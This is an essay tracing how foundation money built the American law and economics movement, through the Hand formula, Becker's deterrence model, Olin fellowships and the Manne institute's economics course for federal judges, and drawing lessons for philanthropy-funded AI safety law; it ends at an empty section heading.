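# How privately funded programs have built new legal fields, with lessons for AI law

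## Law and economics, and how an idea becomes law

Law and economics is the use of economic analysis to explain legal rules and to judge them, usually by efficiency. American lawyers had long used economics in a few specialties such as antitrust, the law of monopolies and cartels. In other fields they argued about rights, blame and justice. Sara Mayeux recounts in *Three Ways of Explaining the Rise of "Law and Economics"* that the economic style dates from about 1960 and became widely influential in the 1970s and 1980s. Every American law student now meets it in the required courses. From the 1970s, foundations and companies helped spread it by paying for programs in law schools, fellowships for future professors and courses for sitting judges.

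This kind of spending, called field-building, pays for the people, posts, training and meetings that a field needs, rather than for a single result such as winning a lawsuit. A legal field is a branch of law with its own scholars, courses, journals, jobs and accepted questions. Doctrine is the body of rules and tests that courts build up in their decisions and apply to later cases. A field can flourish in universities for decades without changing doctrine.

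The AI safety legal community is at an early stage of similar work. Its members are lawyers and legal scholars, including the staff of the think tank LawAI, who say they aim to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Philanthropy funds most of them. Law and economics is a useful comparison because its donors also paid for people and training before courts had accepted its ideas, and enough time has passed to see what effect the money had.

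### How federal courts make law

Congress writes federal statutes, but judges decide what a statute means when its words leave a question open. In some areas, such as accidents at sea, judges made many of the rules themselves, case by case. Lawyers call this judge-made law common law.

Federal trials take place in 94 district courts, grouped into 12 regional circuits. Each circuit has a court of appeals, and a thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears specialized appeals from the whole country, including patent cases. A court of appeals checks whether the lower court followed fair procedures and applied the law correctly, without hearing witnesses or retrying the facts. The courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year, according to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's official website. Their decisions are almost always final, because losing parties take ten percent or fewer of them to the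 Supreme Court, which hears argument in fewer than 100 cases a year.

A panel of three judges usually decides a case on behalf of the whole federal appeals court. Court staff assign panels at random, and the judges play no role in the assignment, as U.S. Courts explains. As Judge Toby Heytens wrote in a 2024 opinion, when a panel decides a legal issue in a published opinion, every later panel and every district court in the circuit must follow it, unless the Supreme Court or the full court of appeals, sitting "en banc", sets it aside. Full-court rehearings are rare. Arthur Hellman points out in *"The Law of the Circuit" Revisited* (2008) that a panel can therefore bind the whole circuit to a view that most of the circuit's judges reject.

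Federal judges on these courts serve for life. Only impeachment by the House and conviction by the Senate can remove them, and nobody can cut their pay, according to U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges*. Once a judge is in office, a donor has no election campaign to fund and no reappointment to influence, so only persuasion remains. A judge who changes their mind at fifty may decide cases for another thirty years.

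Most appeals leave little room for persuasion. At the time Hellman wrote, people without a lawyer filed 40 percent or more of federal appeals, mostly on grounds that had no merit or that precedent had closed off. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit used identical language in more than 900 rulings to reject one foreclosed argument. Even after setting aside such cases, and those where earlier panels contradict one another, Hellman finds "a substantial number of appeals" that could go either way without conflicting with circuit precedent. The party of the appointing president does not decide all of these. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, a study of economics training for judges, point out that judges appointed by the same party often dissent from one another. They add that clerks, the lawyers who assist a judge, often do a significant part of the drafting. Anyone who hopes to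 change doctrine by argument therefore needs to persuade judges and their clerks, and the argument can matter in only a minority of cases.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay off a pier in New York with a cargo of flour and five other barges moored outside it. Two men from a tug that was shifting barges nearby badly readjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines. The six barges broke loose together, and wind and tide carried the *Anna C* against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to see the leak. The bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke adrift. The courts had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the bargee was absent.

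Judge Learned Hand wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). He reviewed a century of rulings on absent bargees, beginning in 1843, and found "no general rule". He wrote that this was because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

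Suppose a $600 precaution would remove a 1-in-100 chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000. Because $600 is less than $1,000, the law requires the precaution, and a defendant who skipped it must pay for the accident. If the precaution had cost $1,500, skipping it would not have been negligent. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident, as *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* explains. If the $600 only halves the chance of the accident, it saves $500 in expected losses, and skipping it is not negligent. The test appeals to economists because of the incentive it creates. A defendant who will have to pay for every accident that was worth preventing is better off preventing it, and has no reason to spend $1,500 to save $1,000.

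Hand did no arithmetic. The panel held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse for his absence. The owner recovered all the damage from the collision but only two-thirds of that from the sinking.

Richard Posner, a University of Chicago law professor who became a federal appeals judge in 1981, later made the formula famous. In 1972 he argued that courts had been reasoning this way all along without writing it down. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* (Wright 2003) rejects that history, arguing that legal academics invented the test and put it into the first Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of accident law by the American Law Institute. Hand took part in the drafting and then mentioned the test in eleven opinions between 1938 and 1949, but never used it to decide whether someone had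 been negligent. Hylton (2024) defends the economic side, arguing that the theory has succeeded in explaining the basis of the common law of torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

Hand did no arithmetic in *Carroll Towing*, which supports Wright. His reasoning supports Wright less, because he applied the formula in words. He weighed the crowded wartime harbor, where crews constantly shifted barges about, against the fact that a bargee "must go ashore at times".

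Juries have been less comfortable with it. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* describes the Ford Pinto case of the 1970s, in which Ford defended leaving out an $11 safety feature by comparing a total cost of $137 million with $49.5 million in avoided harm. The jury found Ford negligent. Maria Calles fared better in the 2000s with a similar calculation, comparing the $50 million cost of childproofing Scripto lighters with $200–270 million in avoidable damages. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could infer negligence, and the parties settled. The article attributes the difference to how the parties added up the interests at stake. Calles also showed that each buyer would pay only cents more, while a family with children stood to lose vastly more. The article also treats some older objections as valid, including that the formula puts a money value on life and ignores the parties'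 wealth.

### Deterrence and the price of an offense

The second example comes from criminal law. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, starts from the assumption that a person commits an offense if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. Gary Becker, a Chicago economist, wrote the expected utility of an offense as

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

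where Y is the gain, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the value the offender puts on each outcome. For an offender who is indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − pf. Take an offense that brings in $1,000 and that the authorities catch and punish one time in four. It stops paying when a quarter of f exceeds $1,000, so the penalty must be above $4,000. The offender in this formula keeps the $1,000 even after conviction. If the court also takes the gain back, a fine above $3,000 is enough.

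Deterrence itself was an old idea, and Becker cited the eighteenth-century Italian writer Cesare Beccaria on it. What Becker added was a way to choose the amount. The aim is the smallest total loss to society, which is rarely the same as zero crime, and Becker wrote that loss as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

Here O is the number of offenses and D is the net damage they do. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the cost of punishing them. The coefficient b is about zero for a fine, because a fine only moves money from one person to another, and above one for prison, because prison costs the public as well as the prisoner.

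If offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the penalty leaves the expected penalty unchanged while reducing spending on police and courts. Taken to its limit, the argument favors catching almost nobody and punishing those few extremely severely. Becker did not think real offenders were indifferent to risk. He cited estimates from state data on seven felonies in which raising the chance of conviction usually reduced crime more than raising the penalty by the same percentage. In his model, that means offenders like risk, and the best policy then keeps both the chance of conviction and the penalty at moderate levels.

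Much of this model does not apply in a courtroom. According to Ash and colleagues, promoters of deterrence theory in criminal law suggested that severe punishment can make up for a low chance of detection. A sentencing judge cannot hire more police, and so controls only one of Becker's two variables, the penalty. Federal judges also face limits on imposing fines, which leaves prison, the costly option in Becker's equation. The same theory could instead persuade a judge that prison wastes money and ruins productive workers, so the model does not determine in advance which lesson a judge will take from it.

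### Explaining the law and advising judges

Posner's 1973 book *Economic Analysis of Law* claimed that common law rules are efficient and also that they should be, two claims that are easy to confuse. Efficiency here meant maximizing value, measured by what people are willing to pay, so a rich person's preference can count for more than a poor person's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* distinguishes several versions of both the claim of fact and the claim of value. The claim of fact may mean that legal rules lead people to behave efficiently, that efficiency determines what the law is, or merely that efficiency makes sense of rules that courts reached on other grounds. The claim of value may be advice to judges on deciding cases, a standard for critics, or a guide for anyone who designs rules. Someone can accept that efficiency explains the law without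 accepting it as advice to judges. For example, they might think that the barge rulings since 1843 follow B < PL, but still hold that a judge should ask what the barge owner owed to the other people in the harbor.

In *Judge Made Law*, Rubin (1998) observes that economists lacked a mechanism to explain why judges, who gain nothing from efficient rules, would keep producing them. Posner answered that judges take satisfaction in efficient decisions and have limited scope to pursue other goals. Others proposed that the law evolves toward efficiency.

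A judge who learns in a privately funded course that the common law has always been efficient has a reason to decide the next open case efficiently, and to regard that as following tradition. If enough judges did so, the teaching would make the common law more efficient, and the claim about it more accurate. A judge who believes neither that the common law is efficient nor that it should be can still use economics to predict how people will respond to a ruling.

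### From donor to doctrine

If private money changed American law by way of ideas, it had to pass through several steps, any of which could have failed:

1. **Money to posts.** A donor pays for a program, chair or fellowship that the law school would not otherwise have had.
2. **Posts to scholars.** The people who hold them write and teach economic analysis that they would not otherwise have produced.
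3. **Scholars to judges and clerks.** The ideas reach those who write opinions, either through courses for judges or through students who go on to clerk.
4. **Judges and clerks to opinions.** Judges reason or vote differently from the way they would have.
5. **Opinions to doctrine.** Later courts apply the new reasoning as a rule.

Each step needs its own evidence. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey of law enforcement theory, which works in the tradition Becker began, credits the John M. Olin programs at Stanford and Harvard. Olin's foundation was the largest funder of law and economics in US law schools. This shows that the money reached scholars, but not whether two committed economists would have written much the same survey without it. For the third step, there is strong evidence that judges were exposed to the ideas. By Ash, Chen and Naidu's count (2026), the Manne institute, a privately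 funded economics course, trained almost half of federal judges between 1976 and 1999. Attendance alone does not show whether any of them ruled differently afterward.

The last step can fail even when a judge supports the idea. Posner and Frank Easterbrook, another former professor, both endorsed the Hand formula as judges of the Seventh Circuit. Wright reports that, as of 2003, neither had managed to resolve a negligence issue with it, and none of their fellow circuit judges had tried.

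Ideas can also reach the courts without a donor. Hand wrote B < PL into an opinion almost thirty years before the first economics course for judges, so economic language in a ruling doesn't by itself show that a donor paid to promote it. Mayeux compares three accounts of the field's rise. The political scientist Steven Teles stresses organizers and the conservative foundations that backed them. The historian Daniel Rodgers treats law as one of many disciplines that adopted the language of markets after the economic turmoil of the 1970s. The law professor Brad Snyder describes a generation of former Supreme Court clerks, including Posner, who rebelled against the cautious theory of judging they had learned as students. Mayeux thinks the three accounts are compatible, and that the money explains why so many others took up an approach that a few had already developed. That is plausible, but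 it makes the donors' influence hard to measure, because the other two forces pushed in the same direction at the same time. The best evidence would compare similar judges or schools that the money reached at different times.

AI law may take another route. In 2019, Saul Levmore expected legislatures and agencies, rather than confident judges, to settle the law on new problems such as autonomous vehicles. If the same holds for advanced AI, donor-funded lawyers will most need to persuade legislative staff and regulators. Unlike federal appellate judges, these officials don't have life tenure or a duty to follow earlier panels' opinions.

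## Paying for law-school programs and future professors

Private donors paid to promote free enterprise at the University of Chicago decades before law and economics had a name. In the mid-1930s Charles Walgreen, who owned a national drugstore chain, gave the university more than half a million dollars to foster "greater appreciation of American life and values" among its students. A literature review by the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, credits the gift with helping to spur the Chicago school of economics and later conservative giving to law and economics.

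Economics reached Chicago's law school partly by accident. Henry Manne, the Chicago law graduate who became the field's chief organizer, recounts the events in a history (Manne, 1993). In 1947, the economist Aaron Director was looking for an academic post. The economics department would not take him without a doctorate, so his friends got him a vacant economist's position on the law faculty. His office was in the library stacks, where he began reading antitrust opinions. He repeatedly found that the judges had used economics badly, and that the facts they stated often pointed to a different result. Edward Levi invited Director to teach the antitrust course with him, and colleagues began to use economics in corporate law, bankruptcy, tax and torts.

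For the next twenty years the approach hardly left Chicago. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), Teles used the internal papers of donors and organizers to reconstruct how it then spread. He describes people learning by trial and error, without a grand strategy.

### Manne's courses and his center

Manne's first attempt was a joint committee on law and economics, which had very little money. He persuaded the national associations of law schools and of economists to form it in 1965. Gindis and Medema (2025), in *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics*, recount that he attracted economists as prominent as Ronald Coase and George Stigler, but that none of them put much work into it. Stigler doubted that a committee could overcome the two professions' indifference to each other. Its only project was a study of products liability, the law on who pays when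 defective goods injure people. Two economists and two law professors debated the study at a one-day meeting at Stanford in March 1969. The economists disagreed with each other about whether economics was much use to lawyers, and so did the law professors. The committee had no money for a second meeting. Manne lost interest, and the committee expired in 1975.

He concluded from this that law professors would have to learn economics before they could judge its value, and that he needed an organization that he controlled and that had regular income.

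In 1971, at the University of Rochester, Manne started a summer course called the Economics Institute for Law Professors, nicknamed "Pareto in the Pines" after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Leading economists taught microeconomics to 25 law professors for three and a half weeks, which Manne later cut to two. The early courses didn't try to connect the economics to law. Manne left that to the professors, who from 1973 had Posner's textbook to help them. To attract good people, he paid each of them $1,000 plus expenses and "some very fancy meals", as he is quoted in Parloff's *Law and economics 2.0* (2008). By 1976 the course had five applicants for every place, according to a magazine profile, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). Close to 600 professors had completed it by 1993.

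Some of the benefit was social. Teles, quoted in *Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics* (Farrell, 2009), argues that most of the profession had refused to take the field seriously. Two weeks of lectures made the concepts familiar, created friendships between mainstream law professors and the movement, and persuaded participants that economics was a neutral set of tools. Manne's course for federal judges also helped make the field respectable, because it was hard to dismiss ideas that judges studied.

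Manne spent much of his career looking for money and for a university that would have him on his own terms. The Liberty Fund, a conservative foundation, backed him early on, and the Olin Foundation did so later. He also asked eleven companies for $10,000 each. At Rochester he had planned a law school built around economics and other disciplines. The university's leaders supported the plan, but by 1973 it was clear that they could not raise the money. Mayeux reports that he turned down an offer from Yale that year and chose the University of Miami, where he would be free to run a center as he liked.

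Henry Manne's Law and Economics Center opened in Miami in 1974. It ran conferences for scholars who had mostly worked alone, and its newsletter reached more than 1,200 academics by 1980. *Law and Economics Under the Palms* (Gindis 2020) describes the Miami years as the time when Manne turned earlier prototypes into a professional operation. In 1980 he moved the center to Emory University. The Urban Institute counts that move as a failure, despite the Olin Foundation's backing, because Emory's administration did not support him.

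In 1986 Manne became dean of George Mason University's law school in Virginia and brought the center with him. The university's president had told him he did not want "just another good law school". Manne made a background in law and economics the standard for new appointments. Two of the ten or so professors already there earned doctorates in economics at the school's expense while teaching half the usual load. Every first-year student had to take a course in statistics, accounting, finance and economics, which Manne had adapted from one the center taught to judges.

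As dean, Manne had more say over a faculty than any outside donor, but his school had little reputation. Farrell contrasts this with giving money to famous schools, where a donor can reach the whole profession but risks seeing the ideas diluted. He reports Teles's conclusion that Olin gained influence but lost ideological coherence, while Manne built a coherent program with less influence. That seems right about George Mason's law school. It fits Manne's courses less well, because they sent several hundred professors back to other schools, where he had no control over them.

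### Why Olin paid for a method

John M. Olin, an industrialist who owned the Winchester Repeating Arms Company, set up his foundation in 1953 but gave it a clear purpose only much later. In April 1969 armed students occupied the student union at Cornell, his old university, and the administration gave in to most of their demands. Olin said the episode hastened his disillusionment with universities. In a 1975 memorandum, the foundation's head, Frank O'Connell, called the work ahead "a battle for men's minds". When Olin died in 1982, the foundation gained another $52 million.

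These details come from Cady (2016), *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism in Legal Academia*, which also quotes James Piereson, O'Connell's successor, on why the foundation chose economics. Piereson had wanted to promote conservative constitutional law, but he believed that a dean would "reject the idea out of hand" and would welcome law and economics because it had academic content. The foundation's officers also expected economics to favor their side without any pressure from them. A former Olin fellow at Yale, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the officers thought economics was inherently more "conservative" and "scientific" than most of what law schools taught.

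The foundation put the money into elite schools, on what Piereson called the "beachhead" theory that others would copy them. It paid for centers, professorships, research by junior faculty, conferences and student fellowships. The recipients included Chicago, Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Columbia, Virginia, Michigan and Berkeley. Stanford's program opened in 1987. Since then it has brought in more than two hundred outside scholars to speak and distributed over five hundred working papers, according to Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics*.

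Olin could choose which schools and scholars to fund, and for what subject, but it had very limited control after that. Although it could decline to renew a grant, a rich law school needed the money less than Olin needed Harvard or Yale. Olin therefore had much more influence over which questions professors asked than over their answers.

For the same reason, much of the money supported liberals. Faculties at these schools chose their own colleagues, most of whom were liberal. Cady cites a 2005 study of political donations by professors at the top 21 law schools, in which 81 percent gave wholly or mostly to Democrats and 15 percent to Republicans. A donor who wanted prestige had to recruit from these faculties. Mayeux quotes Teles as saying that many of the field's most prestigious practitioners "are quite liberal". Some of them used methods Olin had funded to reach conclusions he would have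 disliked.

The choice of method still had consequences. The Volokh Conspiracy writer, who went on to teach at George Mason, gives the example of a historian who refers to "exploited workers" at an academic conference. At a law school, the historian will probably have to define "exploited", but in a history department probably will not. The professor who asks for the definition may vote for either party. Farrell finds a similar effect in politics. In 2008 Robert Litan, an economist and lawyer who had served in the Clinton administration, called law and economics politically neutral while hoping that new regulation would not kill off risk-taking. Farrell thinks few people left of center would have taken this view thirty years earlier, and he counts it as a victory for the movement, though he admits he can't prove the movement caused the change.

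### How much Olin spent

The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, has published two totals. Its *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* puts the total at more than $68 million from 1977 to 2002. Another of its accounts, which gives no dates, lists about $50 million for scholarship within law schools and a further $20 million for individual research and special programs.

The second total is therefore about $70 million, and the two almost certainly cover the same money. The gap could come from rounding or from grants made between 2002 and the foundation's closure in 2005. Both accounts rely on histories of the foundation by John Miller, so neither figure independently confirms the other. A fair summary is that Olin spent roughly $70 million over a little more than 25 years, of which about $50 million paid for work inside law schools. The dated total averages about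 $2.6 million a year, compared with a budget of about $900,000 for Manne's entire center in 1993.

### Stipends at Yale and law for economists

A fellowship can introduce a promising student to a field or support one who would have entered it anyway. In 2000 the Olin Foundation noted with satisfaction that 61 of its former Yale fellows were law professors. Teles suspected that part of this success came from "attaching the Olin brand" to students who would have done well regardless.

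The Volokh Conspiracy writer thinks that is an understatement. When he was at Yale, the law school based financial aid only on need. If Olin paid a student $10,000 that Yale would otherwise have given, the student was no better off, and Yale had $10,000 to spend on something else. The only benefit he could recall getting from the fellowship was an annual reception at a professor's house, since its weekly workshop was open to everyone. He says Olin fellows at other schools received extra money and special seminars.

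His account is one person's recollection, and it concerns the stipends, not everything Olin did at Yale. He credits the foundation with supporting an important faculty program and students' summer research there. He also suggests that the stipends may have persuaded skeptical professors to tolerate the rest. Listing the fellowship on a résumé had some value too, since judges and hiring committees could see that the student was interested in the field. But the number 61 is weak evidence of how many professors the fellowships created.

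Manne's center also taught law to academic economists. An economist who wants to write about accident law needs to know what courts count as negligence and how a decision in one case binds later ones. The center still offered this training in June 2025, in a two-week program in Park City, Utah. The first class began with the question "What is Law?", according to the agenda of the Law & Economics Center's *Law Institute for Economics Professors* (2025).

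### The fellowships for aspiring professors

By the mid-1990s, conservatives could find jobs in law and economics more easily than in constitutional law. In 1996 Piereson asked Eugene Meyer, president of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, how to change the ideological balance of law schools. Meyer saw publishing as a practical obstacle, because a candidate for a first teaching job needed one or two published articles and a lawyer in full-time practice had little time to write them. Fellowships existed, but senior professors controlled them, and he expected those professors to favor the left.

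The two organizations began awarding the John M. Olin Fellowships in 1997. A fellow normally spent a year writing at a leading law school, with no teaching duties. By the time of Cady's study, the stipend was $60,000 plus health benefits. Most of the fellows were conservatives.

Cady collected data on the education, clerkships, jobs and courses of all 50 fellows from 1997 to 2011. She compared the rankings of the schools that hired them and interviewed fellows and their students. Her main placement count leaves out two fellows who took posts abroad. The figures below use her list of individual fellows where it differs from her text.

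| Group | Hired by a US law school | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All fellows, 1997–2011 | 32 of 48 | 67% |
| Mainly law and economics | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| Mainly other subjects | 21 of 35 | 60% |
| Fellows from 2007–2011 only | 9 of 17 | 53% |

Cady compares the overall rate with the 12 percent success rate in the general market for law professors between 1991 and 2007. The comparison overstates the program's effect, as she partly acknowledges, because the fellows were exceptional before they applied. Twelve of the 50 had clerked at the Supreme Court, and 34 had degrees from just five law schools. Teles wrote that it "would be surprising" if such candidates found no academic job at all. Fellows told Cady that the year had given them time to write, references and contacts, and one said that he would not have become a professor without it. Their accounts are believable, but they had reason to be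 grateful to the program. A stronger test would also track applicants the program narrowly rejected.

The program did less well at its specific aims. It aimed to recruit conservatives in fields other than law and economics, but those candidates struggled more, although the groups are small. If the field made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of law and economics would occur by chance about one time in ten. Six of the 32 professors taught at the fourteen highest-ranked schools. Cady reports that the median fellow's first post was at the school ranked 25th, but this excludes nine people whose schools were not ranked in the top 100. Counting those nine at the bottom lowers the median to between 33rd and 34th.

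The later fellows entered a shrinking job market. The number of new law professors who reported their appointments to one widely read blog fell from 155 in 2011 to 70 in 2015. But Cady found that three of the eight unplaced fellows from 2007 onward had lost interest in academic work or left the profession. Excluding those three raises the later group's placement rate to 64 percent.

She also asked whether the fellows spread conservative ideas in class. They had the opportunity, since 28 of the 32 taught at least one first-year course. Yet none of the students she spoke to thought their professor came across as strongly conservative. One was surprised to learn that his contracts teacher had held the fellowship. Some professors without tenure kept quiet for fear of bad evaluations, while others thought it wrong to push their views. A fellow at George Mason said nobody had reliably worked out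 whether she was conservative or liberal.

Cady wrote as a student in a journal that had received $6,000 from Olin in its early years, and she shared the program's premise that law schools discriminate against conservatives. Her findings are still mixed, and they fit the results of the larger grants to law schools. The donors had some success in selecting people but little control over what those people did afterward. A count of professors also misses what fellows did outside teaching. Amy Coney Barrett, a 2001 fellow, taught at Notre Dame for years and joined the Supreme Court in 2020.

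### What would have happened anyway

Law schools were changing for their own reasons. In *One economist's perspective on the law and economics movement*, Tyler Cowen (2009), an economist at George Mason, argues that they had begun to hire for research, and that economic arguments suited this because they were short and easy to check. He allows that Manne may have shifted or accelerated trends that would have become mainstream anyway. Gindis and Medema (2026), in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines*, give Manne more credit, arguing that his summer school drove the field's spread. But they say it succeeded because law schools already wanted social science and because the rival law and society movement, which drew on sociology, failed to establish itself.

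Manne himself wrote in *How Law and Economics was Marketed in a Hostile World* (2006) that the field gained momentum only after economists such as Coase had invented new analytical tools. Olin's grants to elite schools began in 1977, after the most famous of those tools and Posner's textbook had appeared, so Olin can't have caused either.

Mayeux quotes Teles as saying it is "far from certain" that anyone else would have built what Manne built. But even Manne failed when he lacked money or a university's support. The joint committee had eminent members but too little money to continue. The planned law school at Rochester had a willing university but no donors. At Emory he had Olin's support but not the administration's. He did well at Miami and George Mason, where he had money, freedom to run things his way and a university that wanted him. Four or five cases with the same man in charge cannot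 settle what such programs need, but they suggest that money was often necessary and seldom enough on its own.

Teles raised the possibility that law schools had simply become more open to hiring conservatives, and pointed to three whom Harvard hired while Elena Kagan was dean. Cady replied that three was not many out of the 32 professors Harvard appointed in those years. Neither figure shows how many of the Olin fellows would have found posts without the fellowship.

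Donors probably brought law and economics to more schools, and sooner, with more people trained to use it. Somin (2009), a former Olin fellow, argues in the review *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* that legal change needs a supply of trained people as well as a demand for reform. The donors' money probably mattered most where nobody else would have paid, as with summer courses for established professors, and least where it replaced Yale's own student aid. Looking back in 2005 at the foundation's work on campuses, Piereson said, "I'm not sure we were able to change them much."

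### After Olin closed

John Olin told his foundation's trustees to spend everything within a generation, because he thought the Ford Foundation had drifted away from its founder's principles. The trustees closed Olin's foundation in 2005.

By then the field had moved away from what its conservative backers intended. Moderate liberals increasingly dominated it, as they did academic economics, and the work had become so mathematical that many law professors could no longer follow it. Litan, then at the Kauffman Foundation, told Parloff in 2008 that the movement had lost momentum and funding. Kauffman put up an initial $10 million to revive it, with a new emphasis on entrepreneurship and growth. That included $2.8 million for research at eight law schools and $2.2 million for young professors.

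The field survived the departure of its largest funder. Its scholars had permanent jobs, an association and journals, and the subject was part of the ordinary curriculum. Chicago later founded the Coase-Sandor Institute for Law and Economics as part of an effort to "reclaim and solidify its leadership", according to the institute's *Coase-Sandor Annual Report*. The word "reclaim" suggests that other schools had caught up. Stanford still runs its seminar under Olin's name, with speakers scheduled into February 2026. The Searle Freedom Trust took over most of the cost of the fellowships for aspiring professors, which the Federalist Society renamed the Olin-Searle-Smith Fellows in Law.

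Manne's Law & Economics Center also continues at George Mason, which has received large gifts from other conservative donors. By 2015 the Koch family's foundations had given the university about $50 million, according to the Urban Institute. The center's *Henry G. Manne Program in Law & Economics 2025* (2025) includes a paper by Gabriel Weil, a law professor and LawAI fellow, on insuring and reducing AI risk. It deals with defendants who cannot pay for all the harm they cause, so the threat of damages deters them too little.

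## The economics course for federal judges and its measured effects

Manne's courses for law professors could influence the courts only slowly, through students who later became clerks and judges. In 1976 his center began teaching sitting judges. The Economics Institute for Federal Judges, or Manne institute, ran once or twice a year until 1998, with about twenty judges in a class. By 1990 forty percent of federal judges had attended, according to Ash and colleagues. Their study tests whether the ideas those judges heard changed how they ruled, which is usually hard to observe.

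### Two weeks at a resort

The center covered all expenses at a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families, but the judges had little free time. Thomas Curran, a trial judge, recalled his wife saying she saw no more of him there than at home. A *New York Times* reporter described 19 judges taking classes six days a week for three weeks, starting at nine in the morning and sometimes ending at ten at night or later. Manne later shortened the course, but never to less than two weeks.

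Manne invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied. According to Henry Butler, a former director of the program, Manne did this to avoid accusations that he was recruiting judges whom particular donors had singled out, or favoring appellate judges over trial judges. From the second class, in 1977, until the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places, and later applicants had to wait for another session.

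Most of the syllabus was introductory economics. The judges studied supply and demand, monopoly, externalities (costs that fall on outsiders) and the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law favors. They also studied the economics of property, contracts and torts, along with some basic statistics.

The lecturers included Milton Friedman, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who favored free markets, and Paul Samuelson, a prominent liberal. George Priest, a Yale law professor who often taught on the course, did not think this mix made it balanced, because Manne controlled the curriculum. Priest wrote in 1999 that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." In his view, a liberal became dangerous when lecturing on how to improve the world with other people's taxes, and Manne would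 never allow that. The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* quotes the remark at length.

Butler's recollections partly support Priest. Samuelson usually talked about personal investing. Orley Ashenfelter, a labor economist, explained how to predict the quality and price of wine from the weather and then held a tasting. Friedman always began with the case for legalizing drugs. But Butler also said that Samuelson lectured on whatever he liked, so Manne may not have needed to steer him. The 1991 program put Samuelson on a panel about the distribution of wealth, which was not a safe subject.

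Some of the other teaching was openly about policy. In a 1979 *Fortune* article, Alchian said he wanted to show the judges that "what you thought was bad really may not be." He imagined a capsule that could clean all the air in Los Angeles, and said he would refuse to use it. He argued that poor Black residents of Watts, who were used to the smog and paid lower rents because of it, would have to pay $20 a month more. Economists do expect cleaner air to raise rents, but a higher rent moves money from tenants to landlords, so free clean air would still be efficient. Alchian had switched from arguing about efficiency to arguing about fairness to the poor.

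Companies and conservative foundations paid for the center. In 1980 the *Washington Post* counted 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, Ford, Pfizer and U.S. Steel, many of which regularly had cases in federal court. Most of the judges it quoted said they had not known about the sponsors and that the sponsorship would not affect their decisions. Manne had stressed antitrust when he asked companies for money.

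The organizers described the course's influence differently to different audiences. In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative* reports that Manne claimed the influence was diffuse and had no direct effect on how judges decided cases. Butler used to tell judges at the end of a session that if they were doing their job right, there "really should not be many different results" in their cases. But the center's 1982 annual report, addressing "those interested in the impact of our programs", quoted an appeals judge as saying that half the cases from the previous six months had depended at least partly on an issue the judge felt better able to decide because of the course.

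### Comparing judges before and after

Because judges chose whether to attend, a simple comparison of trained and untrained judges would be misleading. Among appellate judges, Republican appointees were about six percentage points more likely to attend than others. Attendees also already used more economic language than their colleagues before taking the course.

Ash and colleagues therefore compare each judge's decisions before and after the course. They then subtract the change over the same period among judges on the same court who took the course in a different year. Suppose Judge A attends in 1980, and the share of cases in which he rules against agencies rises from 40 to 60 percent. Over the same years, the share for Judge B, who does not attend until 1986, rises from 45 to 50 percent. The estimated effect of the course is A's 20-point increase minus B's 5-point increase, or 15 points.

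The study does this for hundreds of judges at once with an equation that, without its extra controls, is

Y = J + C + γ·Z + error

Y is the outcome in a case, such as a vote against an agency. J is a constant for each judge, which accounts for lasting traits such as party or upbringing. C is a constant for each court in each year, which accounts for anything that affected all its judges, such as a new Supreme Court ruling. Z is 0 before a judge takes the course and 1 afterward, and γ is the effect of taking it.

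The data cover about 200,000 published appeals decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal cases before trial judges from 1992 to 2003. Because courts assign cases almost at random, judges on the same court in the same year should see a similar mix of cases. Other researchers have found departures from random assignment in four of the circuits, but in more recent years. Leaving those four out barely changes the main results. Judges also did not sit on more economic cases after the training than before it.

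It is harder to establish why judges attended when they did. A judge who was already warming to free markets might have signed up for that reason, and would have changed without the course. Party did not predict the year of attendance, although age did. The waiting list in the early years helps with this problem, because two judges might both have wanted to attend in 1979 and the one who applied later had to wait. But the records list when judges attended, not when they applied, so the study cannot identify the judges who had to wait.

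The choice of comparison group also limits the findings. The main estimates leave out judges who never attended, because they had different backgrounds and were already developing differently. Many were younger and had encountered economics at law school, or had clerks who had. Antonin Scalia, for example, never took the course but used economic reasoning about car safety standards as an appeals judge in 1985. The estimates therefore do not show how a judge with no interest in the course would have responded to it. They also measure mostly short-run effects, because the judges who had been waiting soon took the course themselves.

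The comparison group includes judges who had already attended the course as well as those who would attend later. If the course's effect on the earlier attendees was still growing or fading, it would distort the comparison. The researchers checked for this and found only a limited problem.

### How the estimates changed

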